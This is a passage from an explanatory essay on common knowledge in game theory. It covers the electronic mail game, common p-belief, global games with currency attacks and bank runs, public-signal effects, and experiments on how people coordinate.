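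This probability is always above one-half, because the reply can get lost only if Lizzi's message has arrived. When *e* is 0.01, it is about 0.503. The same calculation applies to Joanna once her computer has sent at least one message.

The rest of the argument goes up one message at a time:

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that the state is a. There A never pays her less than B, and it pays more if Joanna chooses A too, so suppose that Lizzi chooses A.
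2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the state is a, or it is b and Lizzi's first message got lost. State a is about a hundred times as likely, and Lizzi chooses A in it. So Joanna chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows that the state is b. But she thinks it more likely than not that the message got lost, in which case Joanna will choose A. Even if Joanna is certain to choose B otherwise, B gives Lizzi an average of −4 × 0.503 + 2 × 0.497, or about −1.02. A gives her 0, so she chooses A.
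4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she also knows that the state is b. But she thinks it more likely than not that Lizzi's computer has sent only one, in which case Lizzi will choose A. So Joanna chooses A.

Lizzi reasons in the same way about two messages, then Joanna does, and so on, so both players choose A however many messages arrive. Their average payoff is 1.02 each, all of it from state a, and it stays at 1.02 as *e* gets closer to zero. It jumps to 2 only when messages cannot fail and the state becomes common knowledge. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity.

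The players would do much better if they could commit to a simple rule, such as choosing B whenever their own computer has sent at least one message. With *e* at 0.01, this rule would give Lizzi an average of 1.97 and Joanna 1.99. But when Lizzi's screen shows exactly one message, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time, she does better by breaking the rule. Once Joanna expects this, she no longer wants to choose B when her own screen shows one message. That gives Lizzi a reason to choose A when hers shows two, and the same reasoning repeats for every higher number of messages.

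### What the result depends on

Whether the messages help depends on the size of the possible loss. If a player who chose B alone lost 1 instead of 4, B would be worth choosing whenever the other player was more than one-third likely to choose it. Lizzi's confidence of 0.497 after one message would then be enough, and the simple rule would be an equilibrium. The messages are useless in Rubinstein's game because the better outcome in state b is not risk-dominant.

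The automatic confirmations also make coordination harder, because the players come to expect them and a missing one gives Lizzi a reason for doubt. If Lizzi's computer sent a single message in state b and Joanna's never replied, Lizzi would be 99 per cent sure that Joanna had received it, so B would be worth an average of 1.94 to her. Joanna, if she got the message, could be sure that Lizzi had sent it. Both could then choose B in equilibrium, with much less shared knowledge than a long exchange would give them. They can also do so if the exchange has any fixed maximum length that both players know.

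A mediator can help for a similar reason. Suppose only a mediator observes the state, and sends each player one message in state b. If each message independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a player who receives hers is 99 per cent sure that the other did too. Choosing B is again worth 1.94 on average, and it is an equilibrium for players to choose B when they receive a message, as long as the chance of failure is below one-third. Neither can be certain that the other's message arrived, so they have at most mutual knowledge of the state, but they are in the same position and neither is waiting for a confirmation.

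The induction also requires exact reasoning at every step. In *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002), players use rough induction, skipping some steps, for instance because they count messages in coarse units. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna both read any count of ten or more as "many". When Lizzi sees "many", Joanna sees fewer than ten only if Lizzi's tenth message got lost, which has a probability of 1 per cent. When Joanna sees "many", she can be sure that Lizzi does too. Choosing B at "many" and A otherwise is therefore an equilibrium, and in state b both players see "many" about 83 per cent of the time. As *e* shrinks, their payoffs now rise smoothly towards 2.

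Dulleck argues that the paradox can disappear once reasoning is less than perfect, though he does not regard the electronic mail game as an especially realistic model of communication, or these forms of limited reasoning as especially intuitive. He also describes a model by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which sending and observing messages reduces players' payoffs. In that model, choosing B after enough messages can be evolutionarily stable.

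Each player must also be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this, and so on. A doubt at any level can break this chain. Rubinstein's analysis is purely theoretical, and *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) suggests that people treat a moderate depth of mutual knowledge much like common knowledge.

In some variants, the players get extra evidence about each other. A general might notice, for example, that his messenger has safely crossed the first valley. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) shows that players with such private signs face a further coordination problem over how to evaluate them.

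In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) reports that coordination still fails when messages have more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all together. It may also fail when players decide for themselves whether to communicate. A plan that spreads through overlapping meetings can therefore leave the same doubts as one that spreads by private messages.

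### Messages that arrive at uncertain times

Even messages that are certain to arrive may not create common knowledge in the strict sense. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either at once or after a fixed delay, say one second, and does not state when it was sent. The sender must wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so she must wait one second after getting it to be sure that the sender knows she has it. Because the message may have taken a second to arrive, the sender must wait two seconds after sending it to be sure that the receiver's wait is over. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it.

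Uncertainty about the delay causes the failure, not the delay itself. If the message always took exactly one second, its content would be common knowledge one second after it left. A time stamp from a shared clock would also solve the problem.

People in the same room face a small version of this uncertainty, because they do not all take in an announcement at exactly the same instant. Strictly speaking, they could then never gain new common knowledge. Halpern and Moses answer that only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Often people only need to act within a short interval of each other, which requires a weaker state of knowledge that a reliable broadcast can create. Databases with copies at several sites work this way. The sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, so their records differ briefly and then match.

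Common knowledge is usually defined by what everyone knows at a single instant. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) instead define it by what each person knows at an event she observes, such as sending or receiving a message. The sender must know the fact when she sends the message, and the receiver must know it when she receives the message. Each must also know, at her own event, that the other knows it at hers, and so on without end. Because the events can happen at different times, a note sent by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge in this sense even if the flight takes seven to eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive.

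In one of their examples, two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are right, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be right and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the usual definition, the favourable conditions do not become common knowledge before sundown, so generals who waited for common knowledge would miss the planned attack. But the sender can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the receiver can start when the emissary arrives. This is an equilibrium, and under the new definition the conditions are common knowledge between the sender at departure and the receiver at arrival.

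A message creates this kind of common knowledge only if its sending and receipt "co-occur", meaning that either both happen at some time or neither ever does. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that Aumann's result about agreeing to disagree still holds under their definition. They also study a family of attack games in which a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. In those games, an equilibrium with successful attacks exists exactly when the players can attain common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are right and that both can act in time.

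A messenger who may get caught violates this condition, because a message can be sent and never arrive. The new definition therefore does not help Gray's generals or the players of the electronic mail game. Gonczarowski and Moses do not see this as a defect, because the usual consequences of common knowledge also fail when messages can get lost. They argue that no state of knowledge in such a setting should be called common knowledge.

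## How close to common knowledge is close enough?

Even when no message is lost, people can rarely be certain that everyone else noticed, understood and believed the same things they did, so perhaps nobody ever has common knowledge of anything. Yet people keep appointments and carry sofas downstairs together. Either common knowledge is easier to get than it seems, or joint action requires something weaker.

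### Why people may never have common knowledge

One objection is that common knowledge requires so much certainty that people would almost never have it. If a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is. A member who suspects that someone was daydreaming during the announcement does not know this, so even a slight suspicion prevents common knowledge.

The objection depends on a standard for knowledge so strict that no individual would know much either. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, cites the philosopher Richmond Thomason's view that common knowledge, like one person's knowledge, depends on the circumstances. When the risks are low and nothing unusual is going on, the remote chance that someone was daydreaming may not rule out common knowledge.

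Harvey Lederman's argument in *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017) is harder to dismiss, because it assumes that people know their own minds perfectly and relies only on small gaps in what they know about each other's. In his sailboat case, contestants on a game show look at a mast, which may look slightly taller or shorter to one than to another. A chain of these small possible differences leads from 300 cm down to 100 cm. The contestants can therefore know that the mast is tall enough, know that each of them knows it, and so on for many levels, but not for every level.

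Lederman extends the argument to announcements. A listener cannot rule out that a sentence sounded slightly different to someone else, and enough small differences in pitch and volume would turn words into animal noises. Small changes in colour and shape would likewise turn a person into a rock, which knows nothing. So it is not even common knowledge between the contestants that either of them knows anything. Lederman acknowledges that these arguments need strong assumptions about what is public between the contestants and do not prove that people never have common knowledge, but he thinks they remove the usual reason for believing that people do.

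The chain of reasoning against common knowledge fails if any step is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher Immerman, who argues that people often know some possibilities are ruled out. If both contestants knew that thieves had taken every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, neither would treat 291 cm as a serious possibility, and the chain could not start. This reply defends the possibility of common knowledge in some cases, but not when the mast could have been any height.

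Even if Lederman is right, it would still be sensible for the contestants to press their buttons. Lederman suggests that they can rely on experience. People usually do their part when a joint action is plainly best for everyone, so pedestrians expect others to step aside, and diners expect a neighbour who passes the soup not to drop it. People can extend these expectations to new cases, much as they can usually work out how to use an unfamiliar doorknob. The contestants only need to look at the boat, check that the other is looking too, and press.

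They also need very little confidence in each other. Pressing wins $1,000 if the other presses and loses $100 if not, so it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other has more than a one in eleven chance of pressing. Suppose each plans to press if the mast looks taller than 200 cm. A contestant who thinks it looks exactly 200 cm tall gives the other about a one in two chance of pressing, which is well above one in eleven. Doubts about borderline cases therefore give neither contestant a reason not to press at 300 cm.

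### Reasons to believe, and doubts about rationality

Lewis's account avoids the sceptical argument because it requires only that people have reasons to believe, as Bozdag and Roy argued for the sailboat case. It explains why the mast's height seems public, but it doesn't specify how sure one contestant should be of the other before risking $100.

Another reply is that people can act jointly without common knowledge. The proofs about the generals and the e-mail players assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, proposes dropping that assumption. He imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were not enough, which would sound absurd. He also notes that in experiments on similar games, many people choose the riskier action after a few messages.

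Lederman's model shows how rational players could do this in the electronic mail game. Suppose each message has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost, and B is worth choosing only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. Joanna thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Lizzi is reckless and will choose B once Lizzi's computer has sent one message, even though that choice loses on average. If Lizzi isn't reckless, Joanna expects her to wait until her computer has sent two.

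When Joanna's computer has sent one message, there is a 47 per cent chance that Lizzi's has sent two. Joanna is therefore about 79 per cent sure that Lizzi will choose B, so she should choose B too. A cautious Lizzi who thinks Joanna will probably reason this way can then choose B after two messages. Both players can be rational, and each can be certain that the other is, as long as they are not both certain of each other's certainty. Lederman shows that the doubt can also occur at any higher level.

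However, the doubt has to be substantial. With these numbers, Joanna will choose A after one message unless she thinks Lizzi is at least 37 per cent likely to be reckless. The solution also becomes less secure as the players get to know each other, because each may learn that the other is not reckless, and that the other knows this too.

### Common *p*-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaced knowledge with a chosen level of confidence. A person *p*-believes something if, given their information, they think it at least *p* likely. A fact is common *p*-belief in a group if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end. With *p* at 0.9, people can have up to 10 per cent doubt at every level.

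The exact wording of the definition matters more for *p*-belief than for knowledge. Someone who knows two things knows that both are true, but someone who is 90 per cent sure of each may be only 80 per cent sure of both. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that replacing knowledge with *p*-belief in different standard definitions of common knowledge gives very different concepts. The definition used here, which is the one that matters for equilibrium, requires each person at each level to be at least *p* sure of the single statement that everyone has the required belief.

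The stag hunt shows how high *p* has to be. As before, hunting hare always yields 3, and hunting stag yields 4 if both hunters do it. But now the stag may be absent, in which case hunting it yields 0. A hunter who goes after the stag succeeds only if the stag is there and the other hunter is hunting it too.

Suppose each of these is at least *p* likely. Each is then false with probability at most 1 − *p*, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 2(1 − *p*). Both are therefore true with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Hunting stag is worthwhile if 4(2*p* − 1) ≥ 3, or *p* ≥ 7/8.

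If the stag is absent on one of eight equally likely mornings and the other hunter stays away on a different one, hunting stag succeeds on the remaining six. Each success yields 4, so the average is 24/8 = 3, the same as for hunting hare.

If the stag's presence is common 7/8-belief, each hunter is at least 7/8 sure that the stag is there, and at least 7/8 sure that its presence is common 7/8-belief. If the other hunter hunts stag whenever this condition holds, a hunter does at least as well by hunting stag too. So there is an equilibrium in which both hunt stag whenever its presence is common 7/8-belief, even if neither is certain that the stag is there or what the other believes.

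Some degree of common belief is also necessary for both hunters to go after the stag. A hunter should do so only if at least 3/4 sure that the stag is there and that the other is hunting it. So whenever both hunt stag in equilibrium, each is at least 3/4 sure that the stag is there and that both are hunting it. Each is then also at least 3/4 sure that the other is that confident, and so on at every level, which makes the stag's presence common 3/4-belief.

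Whether confidence between 3/4 and 7/8 is enough depends on how the two doubts overlap. If the other hunter stays away only on mornings when there is no stag, 3/4 is enough.

In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) describe the general result for games with finitely many players and actions. If the players could coordinate under common knowledge of the game, they can come close to doing so under common *p*-belief when *p* is close enough to 1. Common *p*-belief is also necessary for this.

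The required *p* rises with the loss from a failed attack. In Morris and Shin's version of the coordinated attack, a general gets 1 from a successful attack and loses *M* from a failed one. If *M* is 10, a general should attack only if at least 10/11 sure that the enemy is unprepared and that the other division will attack. By the same calculation as for the hunters, a *p* of 21/22, or about 95.5 per cent, is enough to support a joint attack. If *M* is 100, the figure is about 99.5 per cent.

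Common *p*-belief can arise without a public event. When the mediator's separate messages to Lizzi and Joanna both arrived, state b became common 0.99-belief, so the two could choose B.

### Why many confirmations do not produce it

When Lizzi's and Joanna's computers confirm every message, a long exchange gives them many levels of mutual knowledge of state b, but it never makes state b common *p*-belief for any *p* of one-half or more.

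To see why, suppose that state b were common *p*-belief whenever at least ten messages had arrived, and that exactly ten have. The player whose computer sent the tenth message has received no reply, so she is slightly less than 50 per cent sure that it arrived and brought the total to ten. Choosing a different minimum only changes which player has this doubt. If the minimum is zero, it is Joanna, because without a message she thinks state a far more likely.

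If a single message with no reply arrives, it makes state b common 0.99-belief. Lizzi and Joanna then have fewer levels of mutual knowledge than after a long exchange, but more confidence at the levels above those.

Monderer and Samet also considered players who accept a small loss. Lizzi and Joanna's simple rule is to choose B after sending at least one message. Before they see their screens, this rule is an approximate equilibrium, because Lizzi can expect to gain only about 0.01 by planning to break it. After they see them, it no longer qualifies, because Lizzi gains about 1.02 by breaking the rule if her screen shows exactly one message.

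This difference does not matter if the players will follow the rule regardless. Morris and Shin suppose that the first general has orders to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second whenever at least one message arrives. If 1 per cent of messages get lost, both attack 99 per cent of the time that the enemy is unprepared. If the messengers are reliable enough, no other plan gives the generals a higher average payoff, and this one does not need common *p*-belief. If each general instead decides for himself, the plan unravels as Lizzi and Joanna's rule did. Morris and Shin infer that processors in a computer system should usually be easier to coordinate than people with interests of their own.

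Some philosophers compare common knowledge to a frictionless plane, a simplification that makes the mathematics easier. Sbardolini rejects the comparison. As friction falls, a sliding object behaves more and more as the frictionless theory predicts, but adding levels of knowledge in the electronic mail game never brings the players closer to choosing B. He concludes that theories that assume common knowledge describe ideally rational people who differ in kind from ordinary ones. His objection is convincing for levels of knowledge, but much less so for degrees of confidence, because in games with a finite number of actions, raising *p* towards 1 lets play approach what common knowledge would permit.

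Even a very high *p* can be too low when people choose from a continuous range of actions. Morris and Shin consider players who only want to match each other's actions as closely as possible, although the best action for society depends on the circumstances. The players can always match on the best action if the circumstances are common knowledge, but with only common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, they can only settle on a single action for all circumstances.

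Suppose two such players each choose the average of the actions they think the other might take. Consider the highest action that either ever takes. A player takes it only if certain that the other is taking it too, and the other must be certain in turn. The same reasoning applies to each situation that either player cannot rule out, and so on until it covers every circumstance, so both players must always take that action. A hunter with a 10 per cent doubt can act exactly as a certain hunter would, but in this game every doubt changes the best choice slightly, and the other player has to adjust to that change.

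### Global games

Lederman also doubts that common *p*-belief avoids the sailboat argument. The theorems that support it usually assume that everyone is certain of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality, certain that everyone is certain, and so on. He argues that the contestants could then share the same certainty about how their eyesight varies. Suppose each contestant always thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a taller or a shorter mast than they did. Whatever minimum height we choose, a contestant who sees exactly that height is only half sure that the other saw at least as much. The contestants then lack common *p*-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm, for any *p* above one-half.

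This did not matter in the boat game, because pressing required little confidence. When a joint action requires more confidence, small errors in what each player privately observes can decide the outcome. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, coordination games where each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error.

Suppose two firms must each decide whether to invest in a project of uncertain quality *t*. Investing pays *t* if the other firm invests and *t* − 1 if it does not. Abstaining pays 0.

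| Investment game | Other invests | Other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | *t*, *t* | *t* − 1, 0 |
| **Abstain** | 0, *t* − 1 | 0, 0 |

When *t* is common knowledge, each firm does better to invest if *t* is above 1 and to abstain if *t* is below 0, whatever the other firm does. If *t* is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which each firm makes a definite choice: both invest, or both abstain. Both firms prefer the one in which they invest, but if *t* is 0.4, for example, investing is worthwhile only for a firm that thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to invest.

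Now suppose each firm sees *t* with a separate error of up to 0.05 in either direction and has no other information about *t*. If both firms invest only when they see a value above some cutoff *k*, a firm that sees exactly *k* expects *t* to be *k* on average and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other saw a higher value and will invest. Its expected payoff from investing is therefore *k* − 1/2. At the cutoff, a firm must be indifferent between investing and abstaining, so *k* = 1/2.

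Reasoning from the extremes rules out every other equilibrium:

1. A firm that sees a value above 1 invests, because it expects to gain whatever the other does.
2. A firm that sees 0.97 thinks there is about a 24 per cent chance that the other saw more than 1 and will invest. It needs only a 3 per cent chance, so it invests too.
3. Firms that see slightly lower values can now count on investment by any firm that sees at least 0.97. The argument continues downwards as long as a firm that is half sure of the other prefers to invest, which is true above 1/2.
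4. Below 0, firms abstain. A firm that sees exactly 0 thinks the other at least half likely to abstain, so investing would lose at least 1/2 on average. The argument continues upwards in the same way and also stops at 1/2.

The cutoff does not depend on the size of the errors. If *t* is 0.4 and the errors are at most 0.001, both firms know that investing together would pay each of them about 0.4. Each also knows that the other knows this, and so on for many levels. They still abstain, because a chain of small errors connects 0.4 to values below 0, where investing never makes sense.

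Investing is risk-dominant when *t* is above 1/2, and abstaining is risk-dominant when *t* is below 1/2, so small private errors lead both firms to the risk-dominant action. This result requires that *t* can take extreme values at both ends. If the firms could rule out every value of *t* above 1, step 1 would have no starting point, and it would also be an equilibrium for both firms to abstain at every value.

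Making *t* common knowledge can therefore help or harm the firms. When *t* is 0.4, they can both invest, which they would not have done on private information alone. When *t* is 0.8, they can both abstain, although they would both have invested on private information alone. Common knowledge of the payoffs makes more outcomes possible, but the firms still need a reason to expect the good one.

### Currency attacks and bank runs

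Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied this reasoning to currency crises in 1998. Speculators can bet against a currency whose exchange rate a government has promised to hold fixed. If enough of them bet, the government abandons the fixed rate and they profit, but a speculator loses money by betting when most others do not.

In a simplified version, very many speculators can each make a bet that costs 0.3 and returns 1 if the fixed rate collapses. Let *s* be the share of speculators who must attack to break the rate. If *s* is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone attacks and the rate collapses, and another in which nobody attacks and it survives. The theory does not predict which will happen.

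If each speculator instead sees *s* with a small private error, they attack only when the value they see is below a cutoff. A speculator who sees exactly the cutoff does not know whether most others saw lower or higher values, and regards every share of attackers from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so the chance that the share is at least *s* is 1 − *s*. At the cutoff, the speculator is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so this chance must equal the cost of the bet, 0.3, which puts the cutoff at 0.7. With very small errors, a fixed rate therefore collapses if an attack by less than 70 per cent of speculators would break it, and survives if breaking it would take more.

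Many of the rates that collapse would have survived if nobody had attacked, so the crises are partly self-fulfilling. But they are predictable from *s* and the cost of attacking. If a tax raised the cost of attacking to 0.6, the cutoff would fall to 0.4, and rates with an *s* between 0.4 and 0.7 would survive. The version with common knowledge gives no such prediction, because both equilibria exist with or without the tax.

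Bank runs have a similar structure. A bank can usually pay a few depositors who withdraw early but not all of them, so each depositor has more reason to withdraw if many others will. Small differences in what depositors believe about the bank's loans can determine how weak those loans must be before a run begins. Proving this takes more care than it does for a currency attack, because once enough people are trying to withdraw to empty the bank, each additional person in the queue leaves less for the others.

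These predictions assume that people rely mainly on private information. Everyone can see a credit rating, a market price or a central bank's statement, and so knows something about what the others have seen. If such a signal is precise enough compared with private information, both equilibria can return.

### When people lean too heavily on a public signal

A public signal also affects people who face no choice between a good and a bad equilibrium. Morris and Shin argued in 2002 that it can make their decisions worse, because they give it too much weight. Suppose many investors each estimate the value of an asset, and each wants to be close to both the true value and the other investors' average estimate. They all see the same public forecast, and each has a private signal. An investor should give the public forecast more weight than its accuracy alone justifies, because it also helps predict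 the others' estimates.

Suppose each investor's estimate is one-quarter their best guess of the truth and three-quarters the average they expect from the others. Define a signal's precision as one divided by its average squared error, and let the public forecast have precision *a* and each private signal precision *b*. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public forecast a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium, investors give it a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*/4), as if their private signals were only a quarter as precise as they are. With *b* set at 1, the results are:

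| Precision of public forecast | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight in equilibrium | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No forecast** | none | none | 1.00 |
| **0.1** | 9% | 29% | 1.33 |
| **0.5** | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| **1** | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| **4** | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

A very inaccurate public forecast increases the average squared error by a third, because any mistake in it moves everyone in the same direction. Mistakes in private signals tend to cancel out across the group, so they do little to help an investor predict the average.

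The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that making a public signal more precise does harm only when the signal is implausibly poor. Its precision must be below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) times that of the private signals, where *r* is the weight that people place on matching others. This factor is at most one-eighth, which it reaches when *r* is three-quarters, as in the example. Svensson also pointed out that a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none. A central bank with a large research staff will usually meet that standard, but a rumour that everyone has heard may not.

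Morris and Shin also assume that matching others has no value for the group, because other investors' losses offset one investor's gain from being closer to the average. In a stag hunt, both hunters gain when their actions match, so even a fairly inaccurate public signal may be worth having if it gets them to hunt together.

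## What do experiments show about how people coordinate?

The theorems about generals and e-mail players concern people who reason perfectly and are certain that others do too. Psychologists and economists have tested ordinary people in similar games, usually for money. People respond strongly to whether information is public. But many take risks with much less than common knowledge, and some groups fail to coordinate even though every member has the same information.

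### A messenger or a loudspeaker

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) turned the stag hunt into a story about a market. A baker can make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depends on a butcher making hot dogs. The butcher will want to make them only when the price is high enough, and the two choose separately. The team ran four experiments with a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

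Participants learned that the price was good in one of four ways, which gave them different depths of knowledge about their partner:

| Type of knowledge | What the baker learns | Share who tried the joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | The price, but not whether the butcher knows it | About 10% |
| **Second-order** | The price, and that the butcher knows it but does not know that the baker does | Just under half |
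| **Third-order** | The price, that the butcher knows it, and that the butcher knows the baker knows it, but no more | Just under half |
| **Common** | The price, from a loudspeaker that both can hear | About 90% |

The percentages come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an account of a talk by Steven Pinker, one of the researchers. Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave similar averages in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), of about 15 per cent for private knowledge, 50 per cent for shared knowledge and 85 per cent for common knowledge. The figure for private knowledge stayed near 15 per cent when the team varied the payouts or the number of people involved.

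Bakers with second-order knowledge may not have realised how bad their gamble was. Their butcher knew the price but didn't know whether the baker did, and only 10 to 15 per cent of participants with such private knowledge tried the joint venture. A baker who made buns could therefore expect to be let down at least 85 per cent of the time. When the baker had third-order knowledge, the butcher had second-order knowledge, and about half of participants in that position took the risk. This made the baker's chance of finding a partner several times higher, yet bakers were about as willing to make buns in both cases. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* also points out that people's willingness to try the joint venture did not track the payoffs, although it should have if they were weighing the risk carefully.

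The experiments show that publicity leads people to act, but not what happens in their minds when they do. De Freitas and colleagues, including Pinker, compare the loudspeaker to the full moon, which corals use as a cue to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. Corals do this without thinking about other corals, and a loudspeaker might likewise trigger an urge to join in without anyone working out what their partner knows.

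Common knowledge also helps in some games where group members may be tempted to leave the effort to others. Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, studied a game in which a group receives a benefit only if its members contribute enough. The game resembles the vote in which 25 supporters need 13 votes to carry a proposal. They found that common knowledge promotes cooperation by reducing uncertainty.

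### Coffee before nine o'clock

In the market game, the researchers told participants exactly what their partner knew, but people usually have to work this out for themselves. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Thomas Bolander, Robin Engelhardt and Thomas Nicolet designed a game in which players have to work out what their partner knows.

Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they have time to meet for coffee in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. Without contacting each other, each chooses the canteen or the office and then rates how certain they are that the other made the same choice.

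Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that they are in time, but the colleague may have arrived at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know this. Someone who arrives at 8:30 knows that the colleague knows this too, and every further ten minutes adds another level of knowledge. No arrival time makes it common knowledge that both are in time, because a chain of ten-minute steps connects every arrival time to 9:00. Small differences in eyesight connected the tall mast to the short one in the same way.

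Online players started with $10 and lost some of it in each round. A player who declared the highest certainty lost $0.01 if both players went to the canteen, $0.02 if both went to the office and $9.21 if they went to different places. Two players who always went to the office with full confidence would still have $9.80 each after ten rounds. Two who always went to the canteen before 9:00 would go to different places whenever one arrived at 8:50 and the other at 9:00. If all pairs of times are equally likely, this happens in one round out of six and costs each player an average of about $1.54 per round.

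The 680 online players kept an average of $2.36 of their $10. Only 46 of the 340 pairs got through ten rounds with any money left. Another 122 players, students at the Technical University of Denmark who did not play for money, did only slightly better. Players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90 per cent of the time, but those who arrived at 8:50 chose it only about half the time. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time, but when one player arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places.

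Players hardly improved with experience. Online players chose the canteen a little less often after a costly mismatch, but this only caused subsequent mismatches to happen at earlier arrival times. No player settled on always going to the office, the only rule that could protect both players completely.

Players may have reasoned well and still incurred these losses. Hunting hare is safe for someone acting alone, but if one player goes to the office and the other to the canteen, both get the full penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:30 and expects nine out of ten colleagues to choose the canteen at 8:40 does best by going there. A player could understand the argument for the office and still doubt that a stranger would follow it.

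The players' answers after the game are stronger evidence that they were mistaken. The researchers asked them to imagine agreeing beforehand on an arrival time at which it would be safe to go to the canteen. About three-quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there was no such time. Some may have meant only that the canteen would be safe enough. But players also said they were very certain when they arrived early, so many seem to have thought that two or three levels of shared knowledge guaranteed that it was safe.

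### Two errors about what others know

De Freitas and colleagues studied such judgements directly. Their participants made no decisions and only rated what characters in stories could believe about each other. Some stories described public events, and in two other cases the characters learned of the event less openly.

In the one-sided version of the car crash story, Edward sees the crash while watering the garden. Edward's roommate then phones their neighbour Sally to tell her about it, and mentions that Edward saw it. Sally now knows that Edward knows about the crash, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. In the reciprocal version, the roommate also goes outside and tells Edward about the call. Each neighbour then knows that the other knows about the crash, but Sally doesn't know that Edward heard about the call.

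Sixty people read stories of this kind and rated, from 1 to 100, how certain they were that Edward held beliefs such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". They made two kinds of error.

First, people lose track of levels, which the researchers call recursion collapse. Confidence fell as beliefs became more deeply nested, even after a public event, which justified every level. This is probably because long chains of who knows what are hard to keep in mind. The drop was modest for public events, and most of it came between the event itself and beliefs with two levels of nesting.

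The second error, recursion extrapolation, is to attribute knowledge to people who could not have it. It resembles the mistake of assuming that everyone else knows what you know, except that participants made it on behalf of the characters. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards see a student spill coffee in a library. In one version, bookshelves hide the guards from each other, so neither has reason to think that the other saw anything. Participants still gave nested beliefs an average certainty of 30 to 36 per cent, when the right answer was close to zero. In that version, 17.5 per cent thought that beliefs nested to any depth were justified, compared with 89.5 per cent when the guards could see each other.

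Some of this excess may have come from participants avoiding the ends of the scale. This cannot explain all of it, because they also attributed more nested beliefs to characters in the reciprocal stories than in the one-sided ones. A careful observer's answers would not show that difference, even on a compressed scale. Experts can easily make the same error. De Freitas and colleagues report that two of the three researchers at first assumed that the one-sided story justified two levels of nesting, and the third had to correct them.

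The two errors have opposite effects on coordination. People who lose track of levels may hesitate after an announcement that everyone heard, while people who project their knowledge onto others may go ahead when their partner doesn't know a joint plan exists. Projection would help explain why so many bakers made buns after a private message, and why people arriving at 8:40 were so sure of meeting a colleague in the canteen. But the evidence for this link is indirect. Both studies were small, and the participants judged fictional characters and had nothing at stake themselves.

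### When everyone knows the rules and the group still fails

So far, doubts have come from gaps in what people know about each other. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) removed most of those gaps by announcing the rules openly to everyone, but groups still ended up in the worst equilibrium.

Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Some of the resulting payoffs are:

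| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

This is a stag hunt with seven levels of commitment. Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium at any level, and all the players prefer the one at 7. Nobody gains by doing less than the rest, so nobody is tempted to free ride.

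In the first round, the students' choices varied widely. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort after each round, and choices fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students had dropped to an effort of 1, which pays $0.70, when they could have earned $1.30.

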